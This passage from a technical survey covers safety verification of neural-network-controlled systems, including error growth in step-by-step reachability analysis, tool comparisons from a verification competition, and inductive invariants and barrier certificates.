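When differential equations describe the plant, the tool must also enclose their solution over each control period. *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (2025) describes two stages that such programs share. The program first finds a rough set that contains the whole motion during the step, then uses it to compute a tighter enclosure of the states at the end of the step.

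Consider a quantity x that starts at 1 and changes at the rate −x, over a step of 0.1. The rate is never steeper than −1, so x stays between 0.9 and 1 throughout, and this range is the rough set. For the second part, a Taylor expansion gives

x(0.1) = 1 − 0.1 + (0.1²/2)·x(s)

for some unknown moment s during the step. The program doesn't have the value of x(s), so it inserts the whole rough range. The result lies between 0.9045 and 0.905, and the true value is about 0.90484. The enclosure is only 0.0005 wide, but the width is new error that did not exist at the start of the step.

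Higher-order expansions make this error much smaller, and Zhang and Yap's program uses order 20. The error still depends on the size of the rough set, because the program evaluates the last term over the whole set. A plant with an exact step-by-step formula, such as the braking vehicle, doesn't have this source of error.

### How the errors compound

A simple recurrence describes how errors build up. Let e(t) be the largest distance from any state in Sₜ to the nearest state in Rₜ, where the distance between two states is their largest difference in any coordinate. Two numbers describe the computed step:

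- **δ** is the most error that one step adds when its input set is exact.
- **L** is the stretching factor. If the input set grows by a margin e in every direction, the output set grows by at most L·e.

Assume also that a larger input set never gives a smaller output set, as is the case in interval arithmetic. Since Sₜ fits inside Rₜ with a margin of e(t) around it, the computed step turns that margin into at most L·e(t) and adds at most δ:

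e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + δ

If the start set is exact, e(0) = 0. The bound is then δ after one step, Lδ + δ after two and L²δ + Lδ + δ after three. In general,

e(t) ≤ δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) = δ(Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1)

for L other than 1, and e(t) ≤ δt when L = 1. When L is below 1, the bound never exceeds δ/(1 − L). The table uses δ = 0.01.

| L | Bound at step 20 | Bound at step 50 | Bound at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
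| 0.9 | 0.088 | 0.099 | just under 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | 11.6 | about 1,378 |

At step 20, all three bounds might be tight enough for a proof, but by step 100 the bound for L = 1.1 is useless. Better precision helps little in that case. Cutting δ to a tenth lets a calculation with L = 1 run for ten times as many steps before it reaches a given error. With L = 1.1, the same reduction adds only about 24 steps, because 1.1²⁴ is close to 10.

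These are upper bounds, so the actual error may be smaller, and L and δ can change from one step to the next. But the recurrence explains why a tool can do well on a short horizon and fail badly on one a few times longer.

L is a property of the computed step, so the enclosure can grow without bound even when the true loop is stable. In the braking example, the true loop halves any difference in speed at each step, but the calculation that treats u and v separately multiplies it by 1.5. Similarly, the true rotation preserves straight-line distances, but rotating a box and enclosing the result in a new box multiplies the half-width by √2.

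Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, gives a striking case from signal processing. A digital filter computes each output xₙ from the two outputs before it:

xₙ = 1.8xₙ₋₁ − 0.9xₙ₋₂ + input

When Revol simulated the filter with random inputs from a narrow range, its output settled near 14. The same calculation with intervals gave a width of 0.1 at step 1, 117 at step 10, more than 300,000 at step 20 and about 10³³ at step 100. The minus sign is the cause. For numbers, subtracting 0.9xₙ₋₂ damps the filter, but for intervals it adds 0.9 times the earlier width:

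wₙ = 1.8wₙ₋₁ + 0.9wₙ₋₂ + a constant

In the long run, each step multiplies a disturbance in the real filter by about 0.95, while it multiplies the interval width by about 2.2. This example has no neural network, so a more accurate network verifier would not solve the problem.

### Larger sets create more new error

The recurrence treats δ as a constant, but in practice the error added at each step grows with the set. If both bounds on a ReLU's input double, the gap −ab/(b − a) also doubles. A larger set may also leave more units undetermined. Everett and colleagues identify large start sets as a difficulty for the same reason.

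Suppose the new error is δ + c·e(t), where c measures how quickly the relaxation loosens as the set grows. The recurrence becomes

e(t+1) ≤ (L + c)·e(t) + δ

so a calculation with L = 0.95 and c = 0.1 behaves like one with L = 1.05, and its bound grows exponentially instead of levelling off.

For smooth functions, the error of a straight-line approximation grows with the square of the width, which can cause a sudden failure. For example, if the error follows e(t+1) = 0.9e(t) + 0.2e(t)² + δ, it settles at about 0.14 when δ = 0.01. When δ = 0.015, it grows slowly for about a hundred steps, with no clear warning in the first few dozen, and then increases rapidly without bound.

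Tian, Zhi and colleagues recorded such a jump in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022). Their plant has two state variables, both starting between 0.7 and 0.9. They analysed it with Polar, a tool that encloses the network and the plant's motion with polynomials plus an error interval. Between the third and fourth steps, the network's error interval grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47, while the plant's grew more slowly, from ±0.17 to ±0.46. The states in 1,000 simulated runs stayed within much smaller boxes than Polar's enclosures. Tian and colleagues chose this example to motivate their method, so it isn't evidence of how often such jumps occur.

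Errors can grow even faster when a controller chooses among a few separate actions. Suppose a controller pushes a cart left on one side of a boundary and right on the other. As soon as the computed set crosses the boundary, even slightly, the next set has to cover the results of both pushes. A tiny error in the state can then grow as large as the difference between the two actions, and no finite L bounds the growth in that step. Chang and colleagues note that these networks tend to amplify the errors of reachability analysis.

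### More frequent control steps can hurt

Engineers usually expect a controller to perform better when it acts more often, because it responds sooner to new readings. Acting more often also adds steps to a step-by-step analysis, and whether they make it less accurate depends on how each error changes with the length of a step.

Shorter steps reduce integration error. In the Taylor example, halving the step cuts the width of the enclosure to an eighth, so even two half-steps add less error than one full step. An error in the action also usually matters less in a shorter step, because the action has less time to affect the plant. But the number of steps rises in proportion, so the total error from the actions over a given period stays about the same. If drawing a new enclosing set adds a fixed error at every step, the total rises with the number of steps. With L = 1 and a fixed δ of 0.01, the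 error bound after a minute is 0.6 at one action per second and 6 at ten actions per second.

The rotating square shows that wrapping can also get worse. Rotating a box by an angle θ and enclosing it in a new axis-aligned box multiplies its width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|. The table gives the growth over one full turn, which returns the true square to its starting position.

| Steps in one full turn | Angle per step | Growth of the computed box |
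|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | none |
| 8 | 45° | 16 times |
| 36 | 10° | about 199 times |
| 360 | 1° | about 480 times |

As the steps become shorter, the growth approaches a factor of e^(2π), about 535. Revol found the reverse effect in the filters, where computing only every k-th state, with a suitable k, made the interval widths converge again. Revol compares this to sampling a signal less often.

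ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues varied how often the taxiing aircraft's controller acted, without changing the controller itself. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 equal cells and, at each control frequency, looked for the cells from which they could guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway.

| Actions per second | Share of the state space with a guarantee |
|---|---|
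| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

Counting whole cells as reachable adds error especially quickly when steps are frequent. At 5 metres per second and 100 actions per second, the aircraft travels 5 centimetres between actions. If that movement takes it from the edge of one cell into the next, the analysis includes the whole of the next cell, and the following step can start from its far edge. The computed set can therefore advance by a full cell at every step, even when the real aircraft needs many steps to cross one.

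ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues also analysed a controller that acts continuously, using a separate linear model of the network in each cell with an error margin around it. The result was 84%, which suggests that the 0% result was due more to the analysis than to the controller. The 84% is not completely proven, however, because for about 80% of the cells, network verifiers could neither confirm nor refute that the margin covered the network's true output.

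## Keeping long-horizon sets tight, and what it costs

A step-by-step tool can slow the growth of its errors by expressing every later state as a function of the start state, enclosing the set less often, beginning from a smaller set, or working with a controller that is easier to analyse. Each method removes only some of the error and has a drawback.

### Describing later states in terms of the start

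For the rotating square, one 45° turn gives x₁ = (x₀ − y₀)/√2 and y₁ = (x₀ + y₀)/√2. If the tool keeps these formulas and substitutes them into the next step, the result simplifies to x₂ = −y₀ and y₂ = x₀. Both lie between −1 and 1, the exact range, whereas boxing after each step doubles the range over the same two turns.

In a nonlinear system the formulas get longer at every step, so the tool has to shorten them. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the start state plus an interval, called the remainder, that covers whatever the polynomial leaves out. Suppose x₀ lies between 0 and 1 and each step gives x' = x − 0.1x². After two steps the exact formula is

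x₂ = x₀ − 0.2x₀² + 0.02x₀³ − 0.001x₀⁴

A tool that keeps terms only up to the square stores x₀ − 0.2x₀² and adds a remainder from 0 to 0.019.

A Taylor model can also pass through the network, which keeps track of how the action depends on the state. Early tools approximated the whole network at once by sampling its inputs. According to *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), this limited them to systems with a few state variables. Newer tools approximate the network layer by layer. Verisig 2.0 accepts only differentiable activation functions, which excludes the ReLU because it has no derivative at zero. *POLAR* (2021) handles the ReLU with Bernstein polynomials, which approximate a function from its values at evenly spaced points and need no derivatives.

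The remainder is still an interval, so wrapping can enlarge it even when the polynomial is unaffected. Suppose each 45° rotation adds a new error of up to 0.01 in each coordinate. If the tool rotates the accumulated remainder and draws a new box around it at every step, the remainder reaches ±24.7 after 20 steps. *POLAR* limits this growth by adapting symbolic remainders, a technique for differential equations, to the layers of a network. The tool stores each error separately, together with the linear map that has acted on it since. After any number of these rotations, a box of half-width 0.01 still fits inside an upright box of half-width 0.0142, and the 20 errors add up to only ±0.24. However, the tool has to store and update a growing list of boxes and matrices.

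The polynomials also require a lot of computation. A polynomial of degree 3 has up to 35 terms in 4 variables and up to 455 in 12. A polynomial of degree 5 in 12 variables has up to 6,188 terms, and the tool needs one such polynomial for each state variable.

Wang and colleagues distinguish tools that propagate a function of the start state, including Verisig 2.0 and their own POLAR-Express, from tools that propagate only a set, including CORA and JuliaReach. Propagating a function usually gives tighter results for large start sets, nonlinear plants and long horizons, but takes more computation. In their tests against six other tools, POLAR-Express was the fastest and tightest overall.

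A tool that carries only a set from step to step can still preserve the relations among the current state variables. A zonotope is a centre point plus several fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1, so it can capture linear relations between variables but not curved ones. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the coefficients. It can represent the curve y = x² exactly, as the points (a, a²) with a between −1 and 1, which no convex set can do. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant, with a method from *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022).

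JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and ordinary zonotopes for the network. It has to convert between them in every control step, and a careless conversion would lose the dependencies among the variables, so much of its method deals with the conversion.

### Enclosing the set less often

Unrolling several steps before computing a new enclosure removes the error that the skipped enclosures would have added, but not the error from relaxing the network's units. In *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) compared the two extremes, step-by-step ("recursive") analysis and full ("one-shot") unrolling.

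They proved that one-shot bounds are at least as tight as recursive ones for any "separable" verifier, one that describes each unit of the network with its own constraints and shares no auxiliary variables between units. A one-shot query finds the most extreme final state over all values of x₀, x₁, …, xₜ that satisfy the constraints together. The recursive analysis allows x₁ to be any point in the box for step 1, including points that no starting state leads to, and does the same at every later step. It therefore allows every combination that the one-shot query allows, so its maximum is equal or larger.

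Exact ReLU verifiers are separable, and so are those that replace each ReLU with its triangle relaxation. But the result does not hold for every verifier. Chen and colleagues trained a network to imitate an oscillator with two state variables and bounded it with two methods. The one-shot boxes were larger than the recursive ones with a method that passes linear bounds forward from the first layer to the last, but smaller with a separable method that works backward from the output.

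The main test used a network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, trained to reproduce the motion of a cart-pole under an existing controller. The recursive boxes became uselessly large within 8 steps, while the one-shot boxes stayed informative for 30. For the first 8 steps, the one-shot analysis took 161.3 seconds and the recursive one took 3.1 seconds. Each step was 0.05 seconds, so 30 steps cover only 1.5 seconds of motion.

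The gain was much smaller in a second cart-pole model, which had disturbances, separate networks for the plant and controller, and a verifier that needed less computation. One-shot bounds were again tighter, but both kinds of bounds became too loose after 3 steps. Most of the remaining error must have come from the relaxation, which unrolling does not remove.

Chen and colleagues also narrowed the gap without unrolling by enclosing each set in a shape with eight sides instead of four. Each extra side requires another optimisation, and in high dimensions it is hard to choose directions that help.

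Most tools that unroll choose a number of steps between the extremes. Unrolling m steps at a time gives sets only at steps m, 2m, 3m and so on, and the system could be unsafe in between. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) therefore adds separate calculations for 1, 2, …, m − 1 steps.

*TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) automates the choice of m. The user sets a time budget. The algorithm unrolls one step from the start set, then two, then three, until it estimates that a longer query would leave too little time for the rest of the horizon. It then covers the remaining steps in jumps about as long as the longest query it reached. Concentrating effort on the early steps makes sense because an error at step 2 has more time to grow than one at step 20.

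They compared this with one-step analysis and with the OVERT group's hand-chosen jumps. The table gives their results for a car with two controllers. The error is the total volume of the computed boxes divided by the volume of boxes around a million simulated runs, so 1 would be ideal.

| Method | Error, 100 ReLUs | Time, 100 ReLUs | Error, 200 ReLUs | Time, 200 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 37.7 | 10.3 s | 37.9 | 11.1 s |
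| Hand-chosen jumps | 4.90 | 400 s | 5.29 | 378 s |
| Automatic jumps | 3.89 | 117 s | 4.43 | 131 s |

Volume exaggerates the difference, because it multiplies together the excess in every coordinate. Measured by width, the error for the smaller controller fell from 1.88 to 1.28. Across the four test problems, the automatic method needed 20% to 70% less time than the hand-chosen jumps for similar accuracy. The method is a heuristic, so a larger budget doesn't always give tighter sets. With an unlimited budget it becomes a fully unrolled analysis, and the worst-case amount of computation again grows exponentially with the horizon.

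### Splitting the start set

A tool can also divide the start set into pieces and analyse each one. If every piece is safe, so is the whole set. Smaller pieces help because they leave fewer ReLUs undetermined and make straight-line approximations more accurate.

The problem is that the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of uncertain coordinates. Dividing each of n coordinates into k parts gives kⁿ pieces, so ten parts in each of six coordinates gives a million. A longer horizon can also require smaller pieces. In the box calculation for the rotating square, each step multiplies the width by √2 in both coordinates, so keeping the final boxes equally small takes twice as many pieces for each added step. More generally, if each step stretches the computed set by a factor L in n coordinates, each added step multiplies the number of pieces by Lⁿ. With L = 1.1 and six coordinates,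 ten more steps require about 300 times as many pieces.

The 2026 competition shows how much tools differ in their need for splitting. Sasaki and colleagues ran CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on the same hardware. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models for the plant with linear bounds on the network. The table leaves out immrax because it assumed that the controller acts continuously, which changes the problem. (On the single pendulum, immrax found a violation under that assumption, while the other three tools proved the original version safe.)

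| Problem | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 20 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s (12 pieces) | 66 s (240 pieces) |
| Unicycle | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s (21 pieces) |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 20 | no proof | 67 s (225 pieces) | 825 s (72 pieces) |
| Quadrotor | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s (1,024 pieces) | no proof |
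| Navigation, standard controller | 30 | 412 s (recursive splitting) | 135 s (640 pieces) | no proof |
| Navigation, robustly trained controller | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s (25 pieces) | 7.6 s |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its controller has to bring it to a given altitude and hold it there. Six of the variables start anywhere within ±0.4, and the other six start at zero. CROWN-Reach split the ranges of three uncertain variables into eight parts each and a fourth into two, and left the other two whole, which made 1,024 pieces. Splitting all six into eight parts would have made 262,144 pieces and taken about ten days at the same rate.

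CORA was about 100 times as fast on this problem, but it could not prove the double pendulum safe, which both other tools did by splitting. The best method therefore depends on which error dominates in the system.

JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property only when the six variables started within ±0.004, a range 100 times narrower than the original. Covering the original start set with boxes of that size would take 100⁶, or a trillion, boxes. At about 10 seconds per box, this would take a single machine more than 300,000 years. Larger boxes might work in some coordinates, but a proof for one tiny start set is far from a proof for the full one.

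Graphics processors can analyse many pieces of a start set at once. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents a tool that does this. It uses mostly linear Taylor models, whose size grows only with the square of the number of variables. In one test, dividing the start set into eight pieces cut the volume of the result from 91.9 to 27.6, while the running time rose from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

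Parallel hardware reduces the time per piece but not the number of pieces needed. Shen and Chou also analysed a robot arm with 10 joints and 40 state variables over 100 steps. Using 512 pieces reduced the computed range of the arm's tip by 13% in one direction and 27% in the other, but both ranges were still more than 40% wider than those from 100,000 simulated runs. Splitting the range of every state variable in half would take about a trillion pieces.

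### Training a controller for tighter sets

The navigation problem allows a direct comparison of two controllers with the same task, start set and architecture, which has two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. One controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the network using individual states. The other was trained using whole sets of nearby states, which discourages large changes in the action when the state changes slightly.

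CORA needed 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the robustly trained one. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach produced no proof for the standard controller, but produced one for the robust controller in under 8 seconds without splitting. The networks are the same size, so the number of ReLUs can't explain the difference. This is only one pair of controllers, but the robust one was much easier to verify with all three tools, which use different methods.

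Shen and Chou put reachable sets into the training objective itself. Their training minimises

prediction or tracking error + λ·log(1 + V)

averaged over many start sets. V is the sum of the widths of the computed sets over all steps and coordinates, and λ sets how much the width matters. Early in training the sets can be so large that the second term gives no useful guidance, so they begin with one-step predictions and gradually lengthen the horizon. On a quadrotor and a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, this gave much tighter sets with slightly worse prediction or tracking.

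This approach produces a new controller, so it cannot verify a network that is already in use, and users may not accept the loss in performance. Rewriting the network as an equivalent decision tree avoids both problems. Chang and colleagues did this in under a minute for each of their controllers, and it made step-by-step verification up to 21 times faster on MountainCar and up to twice as fast on CartPole. Their method applies only to controllers with discrete actions.

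### How far current tools get

The competition's networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's contest, which had the same 12 problems and one more tool, NNV. For the four tools that returned in 2026, Sasaki and colleagues found essentially the same set of proofs, violations and unresolved problems. JuliaReach became faster after its developers reorganised its Taylor-model software, and its time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, but the speedup did not settle the problems that had remained open.

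CartPole was one of the hardest benchmarks. In the competition's version, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 control steps. During the last two seconds, the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. CORA proved this in 227 seconds, but only after its developers cut each start range to 40% of its width, which left less than 3% of the start set's original volume. No other tool reported a proof.

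Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the repeated interaction between network and state causes the difficulty, because frequent control steps may make the overapproximation grow too much. This explanation fits the recurrence for accumulated error, though the organisers did not test it by changing the control period. The strict requirement probably also contributes, since an error of 0.001 is enough to make the proof fail.

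CORA completed all 500 steps from the smaller start set, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. The computed range for the cart's position shrank from ±0.04 to within ±0.001, so the controller must have drawn the states together faster than the analysis widened the range. From the full start set, the widening may have been faster.

Shen and Chou's results also depend heavily on the system. Their head-to-head tests covered only 10 steps. With a randomly initialised network as the plant, their tool was about 100 times as fast as one that bounded all the steps jointly, and its sets were only slightly larger. In another test, they followed six linked quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, for 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. This took 0.2 seconds to compute, and the computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from simulation.

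A single quadrotor under a neural controller was harder. When Shen and Chou extended its horizon to five times the original length, 42% of the runs ended with sets of infinite size. Splitting the quadrotor's three orientation angles into eight pieces in total reduced this to 24%. Among the runs that stayed finite, the median computed volume fell from 18.6 to 6.2 times the sampled volume. These ratios exclude the runs with infinite sets, so they understate how loose the analysis had become.

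A method for tightening the sets can extend the proof by a few steps in one system and by hundreds in another, and users usually have to run the tool to find out how many. Even if the last set is tight, the proof covers only the steps up to its horizon unless the tool can also show that the closed-loop system never leaves the states already covered.

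## Inductive invariants and what they guarantee

A verifier can prove safety beyond any fixed horizon by using an inductive invariant instead of following the closed loop step by step. The calculation then no longer depends on the horizon, and the difficulty is instead finding a suitable set.

### The three conditions

A set of states S is an inductive invariant if it meets three conditions:

- **Start:** every state in I is in S.
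- **Step:** for every x in S, the next state f(x, π(x)) is also in S.
- **Safety:** no state in U is in S.

These conditions guarantee safety for all time, by induction on the number of steps. Let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be any run of the closed loop. The start condition puts x₀ in S. If xₜ is in S, the step condition puts xₜ₊₁ in S. Every state of the run is therefore in S, and by the safety condition none of them is in U.

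Zhou and Tripakis write the same conditions as logical implications and say the step condition is often the hardest to check. This condition involves one copy of the network and one of the plant, however long the system runs, but it must hold for every state in S, including states that no run reaches. The network's behaviour outside S doesn't matter, so in their cruise-control proof Teuber and colleagues check the network only in states that satisfy the invariant.

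In computer science, an invariant is any statement that is true in every reachable state, whether or not it meets the step condition. Control engineers usually reserve "invariant set" for a set the system cannot leave. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set forward invariant when the controller is fixed.

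A set is control invariant if some permitted controller could keep the system inside it. This is a weaker guarantee, because the trained network may not output the safe action. Suppose the braking vehicle is at p = 0.5 with speed 0.4. An action of u = −0.4 would stop it at 0.9, but the controller u = −0.5v reduces the speed by only 0.2, so the vehicle hits the wall.

### True statements that are not inductive

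Under the controller u = −0.5v, the braking vehicle's position p never exceeds 0.9 from any allowed start. The statement p < 1 is therefore true in every reachable state, but it isn't inductive, because the state p = 0.9, v = 0.4 satisfies it and the next position is 1.3.

That state is a counterexample to induction, a state inside the candidate set whose next state lies outside. It doesn't show that the vehicle is unsafe, because no run reaches it. The vehicle can have a speed of 0.4 only at the start, when its position is at most 0.1. Induction fails because p < 1 doesn't limit the speed.

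The remedy is to strengthen the candidate by adding conditions that exclude the counterexample but keep every reachable state. A vehicle at position p with speed v ends up at p + 2v, which suggests the set

v ≥ 0 and p + 2v < 1

This set meets all three conditions:

- **Start:** v is never negative at the start, and p + 2v is at most 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9.
- **Step:** v' = 0.5v is still not negative, and p' + 2v' = (p + v) + v = p + 2v, which is still below 1.
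- **Safety:** since v ≥ 0, p is at most p + 2v, so p < 1.

The set needs both inequalities. Without v ≥ 0, it would include a vehicle past the wall, at p = 1.2 with velocity −0.2.

A stronger statement can be easier to prove by induction. The step condition uses the statement as both its assumption and its conclusion, so a stronger candidate lets the proof assume more.

Some counterexamples to induction reveal a real danger. With the gentler controller, u = −0.3v, the same candidate fails at p = 0.1, v = 0.4, where p + 2v rises from 0.9 to 1.06 in one step. The vehicle is allowed to start in this state, so no strengthening can exclude it, and from there the vehicle hits the wall. In general, deciding whether the system can reach a given counterexample may be as hard as the original safety problem.

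### Why the shape matters

Rotating a square by 45°, with x' = (x − y)/√2 and y' = (x + y)/√2, shows that a system may have an invariant of one shape but not of another. Rotation preserves distance from the origin, so every disc centred there is closed under the step. The starting square fits inside the disc of radius √2, so if the unsafe set is x ≥ 1.5, that disc proves safety for all time.

No upright box can do the same. If a box has widths a and b, then after one step the ranges of x and y are both (a + b)/√2 wide. For the result to fit inside the original box, that width must be at most a and at most b. Adding these two inequalities gives √2(a + b) ≤ a + b, which is impossible unless both widths are zero.

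A regular octagon centred on the origin would work, because a 45° turn maps it onto itself. If each step turned the state by only 1°, a polygon would need at least 360 sides. The disc needs one quadratic inequality in both cases. A search restricted to boxes, or to polygons with few sides, would fail on the 1° system even though it is safe and has a simple invariant.

### The smallest and largest invariants

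Let R be the set of all reachable states, the union of R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on. R contains every start state, and a step from a reachable state always leads to another reachable state. If the system is safe, R also excludes the unsafe states, so it is an inductive invariant. Every other inductive invariant contains R, by the same induction that proves safety, so R is the smallest one. A system is therefore safe exactly when it has an inductive invariant.

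The rotating square turns into a tilted square and then back into itself, so R is the eight-pointed star that the two squares form together. For the braking vehicle, R is a union of infinitely many parallelograms. After t steps, the speed v lies between 0 and 0.4/2ᵗ, and the position p lies between 2(2ᵗ − 1)v and 2(2ᵗ − 1)v + 0.1. The larger set defined by v ≥ 0 and p + 2v < 1 takes only two inequalities to describe.

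A step-by-step calculation also produces an invariant if it stops adding new states. If the computed set Sₜ₊₁ is contained in the union of S₀ through Sₜ, and that union avoids U, then the union is an inductive invariant. This holds even though the individual sets are overapproximations.

There is also a largest inductive invariant for a safe system, which consists of all states from which the closed loop stays safe forever. One way to look for it is to begin with all the safe states and repeatedly remove those whose next state is outside the current set. For the braking vehicle, this gives

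p < 1, then also p + v < 1, then p + 1.5v < 1, then p + 1.75v < 1, …

The coefficient of v approaches 2 but never reaches it, so the procedure never finishes. Li and colleagues avoid this problem when searching for control invariant sets by dividing the state space into finitely many boxes. Each round either removes at least one box or ends the search. However, the final set may be smaller than the largest control invariant set, and may then leave out some of the initial states.

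Some safe closed loops with a ReLU controller and a piecewise-affine plant have no invariant made of finitely many polytopes. If they all had one, a program could alternate between testing longer unrolled runs and testing more complicated collections of polytopes with rational corners. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the program would decide unbounded reachability, which is undecidable. The same argument applies to any other family of sets whose members a program can list and check.

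### Bounded disturbances

When a disturbance w acts on the plant, the step condition has to hold for every value that w may take:

for every x in S and every w in W, f(x, π(x), w) is in S

The proof of safety is otherwise unchanged and covers every sequence of disturbances. A set that meets this stronger condition is a robust invariant.

The original braking controller has no robust invariant, however small the limit on w, because it reacts to speed but never corrects the position. With v' = 0.5v + w, each step changes p + 2v by 2w, so a constant push toward the wall eventually makes the vehicle hit it.

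Suppose instead that the controller aims to stop the vehicle at p = 0.5:

u = −0.5v − 0.05(p + 2v − 0.5)

Write q for p + 2v. Substituting u into the plant's equations gives

q' − 0.5 = 0.9(q − 0.5) + 2w
v' = 0.5v − 0.05(q − 0.5) + w

so each step now removes a tenth of the gap between q and 0.5. For disturbances of at most 0.001 in either direction, the set

q ≤ 0.9 and v ≥ −0.045

is a robust invariant. It contains all the starts. After one step, q is at most 0.5 + 0.36 + 0.002 = 0.862, and v is at least −0.0225 − 0.02 − 0.001 = −0.0435, so both inequalities still hold. Since p = q − 2v, the position is at most 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99. The vehicle is safe for all time, under the same disturbance that drove it into the wall by step 53 with the old controller.

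The slack in these inequalities also allows for approximate verification. If a network verifier's estimate of the action is off by up to 0.0015, the effect on the next speed is the same as raising the disturbance bound to 0.0025, and S is still closed under disturbances of that size. In step-by-step reachability, the error would carry over into the next step's input set. Here every step starts again from S, so the same slack covers the error each time.

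The earlier invariant, v ≥ 0 and p + 2v < 1, has no such room. The value of p + 2v does not change from step to step, so any error in the bound on the action makes the check fail. An approximate tool may therefore be unable to confirm an invariant that is mathematically correct.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate describes the invariant with a function B that gives each state a number. In discrete time the conditions are:

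- **Start:** B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in I.
- **Step:** if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ 0.
- **Safety:** B(x) > 0 for every x in U.

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant. For the original braking vehicle, one barrier certificate is

B = max(p + 2v − 0.9, −v)

which is at most 0 exactly when v ≥ 0 and p + 2v ≤ 0.9.

Liu (2020), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, compares this step condition with more demanding ones that are common in practice. With the sign convention used here, one family requires

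B(x') ≤ (1 − η)B(x)

for a fixed number η between 0 and 1. At η = 1 it becomes the basic condition for states with B(x) ≤ 0. At η = 0, B may never rise. The braking certificate meets the condition with η = 0.5 inside its invariant, but not with η = 0. At p = 0, v = 0.1, for example, B rises from −0.1 to −0.05 in one step, though it never becomes positive.

The stricter conditions exclude some valid certificates but can make the search easier. If two functions satisfy the inequality over the whole state space with the same η, so does their average. The functions that satisfy it therefore form a convex set, which suits efficient optimisation methods. The basic condition lacks this property because the states it applies to depend on B.

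*Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) introduced barrier certificates in continuous time as a way to prove safety without computing reachable sets. The step condition applies only at the boundary, where B = 0, and requires that B not increase there as the system moves under any allowed disturbance. A continuous path must cross the boundary to leave the set, but a discrete step can jump over it, so the discrete condition has to cover the whole set.

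Liu points out that the original boundary condition is unsound and that B must strictly decrease. For example, let x increase at a constant rate of 1, let the initial states be x ≤ −1 and the unsafe states x ≥ 1, and take B = x³. B is zero only at x = 0, where its rate of change, 3x², is also zero. The original condition therefore holds, but the system still moves from the initial state x = −1 to the unsafe state x = 1.

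Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, give an example that meets the strict condition. Their nonlinear system has two state variables, starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The certificate B = x₁² + x₂² − 1 defines the invariant, which is the disc of radius 1 around the origin. They proved that B falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the invariant's edge. They also used Lean, a proof checker, to confirm the general theorems showing that such conditions imply safety.

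### What converse theorems promise

A converse theorem shows that if a system is safe, then a certificate exists. If B can be any function, the result is immediate because B can be 0 on the reachable states and 1 everywhere else, but that function is as hard to describe as the reachable set. The interesting theorems concern continuous or smooth functions.

Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, notes that some safe continuous-time systems have no barrier certificate with the strict boundary condition. He proves that such a certificate exists if the system is robustly safe, meaning it stays safe under all sufficiently small disturbances. The theorem also assumes that the safe states form a bounded region and that the start and unsafe sets do not touch. Wisniewski and Sloth proved a robust version in 2016, but only for Morse–Smale systems, whose overall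 pattern of motion stays the same under small changes to the equations.

Ratschan also connects invariants with finite horizons. If a system is robustly safe and its safe region is bounded, the states that a slightly disturbed version of the system can reach within some finite time form an inductive invariant. The theorem guarantees that such a time exists but gives no formula for it, so users can't determine from it how far to unroll.

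Liu proves a discrete-time version. If the system is safe under disturbances of up to δ, and its reachable states stay away from the boundary of the unsafe set, then for every limit below δ there is a smooth barrier function valid for all disturbances within that limit. The theorem also requires either that one step increase the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor, or that the reachable states stay in a bounded region. A ReLU controller with an affine plant always meets the distance condition, so the theorem applies to many of the closed loops in this literature.

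Robust safety is sufficient but not necessary for a barrier certificate to exist. The original braking vehicle is not robustly safe, yet it has one. In *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, Maghenem and Sanfelice describe a safe system with smooth equations that has no continuous barrier function of the state alone. They also show that, under mild conditions, every safe system has a barrier function that may change with time as well as state.

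*Converse Barrier Certificates for Finite-time Safety Verification of Continuous-time Perturbed Deterministic Systems* (2024) proves a similar result for finite horizons. Step-by-step reachability produces this kind of time-dependent certificate because it uses a separate set Sₜ for each step. An inductive invariant is the special case in which the same set works at every step.

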